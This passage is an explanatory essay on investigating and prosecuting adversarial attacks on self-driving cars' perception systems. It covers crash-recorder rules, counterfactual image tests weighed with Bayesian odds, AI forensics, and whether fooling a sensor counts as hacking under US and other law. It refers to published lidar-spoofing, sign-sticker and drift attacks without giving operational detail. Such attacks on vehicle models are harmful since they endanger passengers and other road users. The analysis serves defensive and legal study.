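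An ordinary crash recorder stores measurements such as speed and braking around a collision. A proposed amendment listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R160* (2026) excludes the vehicle's identity, its location and the date and time of the event from the recorder's scope. This protects drivers' privacy, but an investigator with only these records can't tell whether ten strange incidents happened on the same street in one evening. The records also omit what the cameras captured.

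The new recorders for automated driving should store more data. A correction to the draft regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires camera images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. The working group has also agreed definitions for recording the objects the vehicle detected, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026).

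An investigator can identify perception errors by comparing the images with the list of detected objects, for example when an image shows a pedestrian who isn't on the list. At 60 km/h, a vehicle travels about 117 metres in seven seconds, slightly more than the distance at which Sato and colleagues began their lidar attack, so the recording would include the whole approach. But the false light that reached the lidar might not appear in a camera image, so the investigator would also need the lidar's measurements to find the cause.

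A short recording captures sudden attacks better than gradual ones. At the rate of drift in Khazraei and colleagues' simulation, a recording of the seven seconds before a crash would capture about 18 centimetres of sideways movement and miss the earlier 2.8 metres of a two-minute drift. JackZebra might leave no recording at all, because its victims arrived at the wrong place without a collision or any other event likely to trigger one.

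### Telling an attack from a fault

If the recorded images survive, an investigator can test whether a suspicious pattern contributed to an error by hiding the pattern in the images and running the vehicle's model again. If the error disappears, the pattern probably contributed to it. This is close to the counterfactual analysis that Aliman and colleagues had in mind. The test requires the exact model the vehicle was using at the time, which a routine update may have replaced before anybody investigates. Manufacturers therefore need to archive every version and record which one each vehicle was running.

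Even a clear result doesn't prove an attack, because an innocent advertisement or reflection can also confuse a model. Let $E$ be the finding that the error disappears when the investigator hides the object. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{attack}\mid E)}{P(\text{fault}\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid\text{attack})}{P(E\mid\text{fault})}\times\frac{P(\text{attack})}{P(\text{fault})}$$

The last fraction compares how common attacks and ordinary faults were before the test. If the test gives this result for 90 per cent of attacks and 5 per cent of ordinary faults, the result multiplies the odds of an attack rather than a fault by 18. But if only one unexplained error in a thousand were an attack, the probability of an attack after this result would still be less than 2 per cent. The investigator needs further evidence, such as the same pattern in several incidents or the machine that carried the pattern.

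Schneider and Breitinger (2020), in *Towards AI Forensics*, consider how to examine an attacker-controlled machine. They call AI "malicious by design" when a criminal acquires a system and alters it to do harm. Their example is a delivery drone that someone has altered to drop its package on a person. The owner then restores the original settings to make the event look like an accident.

The study leaves out adversarial inputs because other researchers had covered them, but its methods could apply to the attacker's side when one machine attacks another. It distinguishes cases by what the investigator can obtain: the training data, recordings of the system's decisions, the suspect machine itself or one like it, and its internal workings. The investigator then checks whether the suspect machine reacts more strongly than comparable machines to objects connected with the incident.

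If an attacker's car carries a screen, the most revealing evidence might be the stored patterns and the software that selected them. A copy of the victim's perception model would be even harder to explain innocently. A drone that carries only a printed board may contain no such data, so the board itself would be the evidence. Schneider and Breitinger warn that investigators may struggle to recreate an identical model, because training involves chance and some hardware gives slightly different results each time. A system that keeps learning after the incident also keeps changing. They used a fictitious case study because they knew of no publicly disclosed case of AI built to be malicious.

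### Whether fooling a sensor is hacking

If investigators identify an attacker, prosecutors have to decide what crime he committed. In *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?*, Calo, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) examined this question under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main American hacking law. Three of the five authors had worked on the stop-sign stickers. In one of their hypothetical cases, the founder of a driverless-car company defaces stop signs near a competitor's plant. One of the competitor's cars then misses a sign and causes a crash that injures someone.

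The founder never enters the car's computer, so the usual charge of unauthorised access is hard to apply. Another part of the Act makes it a crime to knowingly cause the transmission of "a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally damage a protected computer without authorisation. Courts have interpreted "protected computer" so broadly that the term would almost certainly include a car's computer. The prosecution would also have to show one of several serious consequences, such as losses of at least $5,000, an injury or a threat to public safety, and the crash meets this requirement.

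The other elements are in dispute. A prosecutor could argue that the altered sign transmitted information to the car. In *United States v. Mitra*, a court accepted that a radio signal jamming a police and emergency dispatch system was a transmission under the Act. Calo and colleagues observe that courts tend to read the law broadly when public safety is at stake.

The defence could reply that the founder bypassed no security measure and that the car's camera is meant to take in whatever is on the road. In *United States v. Kane*, a gambler found that pressing a certain sequence of buttons made a poker machine pay out. The court refused to treat this as hacking because he had not circumvented any protection. Calo and colleagues think it is a stretch to equate small changes in the visible world with sending code, and conclude that the law is unclear.

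The argument for applying the Act gets stronger as the attack becomes more like a signal. False laser echoes aimed at a lidar most closely resemble the radio signal in *Mitra*, followed by a screen that changes its pattern for one victim. A painted car body is closer to the defaced sign. An attacker who misleads the victim only by driving sends nothing beyond what every vehicle shows to others, so a hacking charge would be very hard to sustain.

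If an attacker aims to stop a vehicle, the stoppage might also count as damage. In another case, a court found that floods of calls and emails had damaged a company's systems because they reduced its ability to use them. A false wall that keeps a robotaxi stopped similarly interferes with its use.

A broad reading of the Act would create other problems. It could cover someone who wears make-up to avoid facial recognition, since this also shows a camera a misleading input, but Calo and colleagues doubt that most people would consider this a crime. The Act also punishes attempts, so it is unclear whether a person who defaces a sign has tried to attack every passing car, including those with human drivers. An attack from a vehicle that follows one chosen car is easier to judge because the target is clear.

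Researchers face the same uncertainty. The Act has no exception for research, and companies can sue under it or report people to prosecutors. Calo and colleagues recommended an exemption for tests of AI's resilience. In 2022, the US Department of Justice adopted a policy of not charging good-faith security research under the Act. The policy reduces the risk of prosecution, but it is easier to withdraw than a law and doesn't stop companies from suing. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed what it means to exceed authorised access to a computer. That ruling was about people who misuse access they already have, so it doesn't settle whether a misleading object is a transmission that causes damage.

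Other countries' hacking laws raise similar questions. The Budapest Convention, the main international treaty on cybercrime, defines illegal access as entering a computer system without right. A separate offence covers seriously hindering a system by inputting data. A court would have to decide whether showing a picture to a camera counts as inputting data.

### Other offences and the manufacturer's duties

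An attacker who causes a crash could be charged with murder, manslaughter, assault or criminal damage, depending on the result and his intentions, even though hacking law fits the attack badly. He could face the same charges if he had cut a car's brake cables. Prosecutors would have to prove that he caused the harm and either intended it or was reckless about it, and the recorded images and the contents of his machine would matter as evidence.

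Some traffic offences apply before anyone is hurt. In England and Wales, the Road Traffic Act 1988 makes it a crime to intentionally cause anything to be "on or over a road" without lawful authority or reasonable cause, if the danger would be obvious to a reasonable person. This could cover a drone that hovers in front of a car with a hostile pattern, though a jury might find the danger less obvious if the pattern looked like harmless decoration. If a hijacked vehicle ends up at the wrong address without crashing, the crime could be kidnapping if there are passengers, or theft if the target is the cargo.

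If the attacker took over someone else's robot to carry the pattern, breaking into that robot's computer is ordinary hacking, whether or not a court decides that showing the pattern to the victim's camera is too. Prosecutors then have a simpler charge, but it covers only the preparation and not the harm to the victim's machine.

The hacking law does not hold a company liable for making a product that is easy to attack. Calo and colleagues worry that if tricking a machine isn't hacking, companies will have too little reason to make their models robust. The US Federal Trade Commission has taken action against firms with inadequate computer security for unfair or deceptive practices. Calo and colleagues suggest that it could also treat poor resistance to known adversarial techniques as unfair, without having to decide whether the attacker is a hacker. It is hard to say how easily an attacker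 must be able to fool a product before selling it becomes unfair, since no current model resists every attack.
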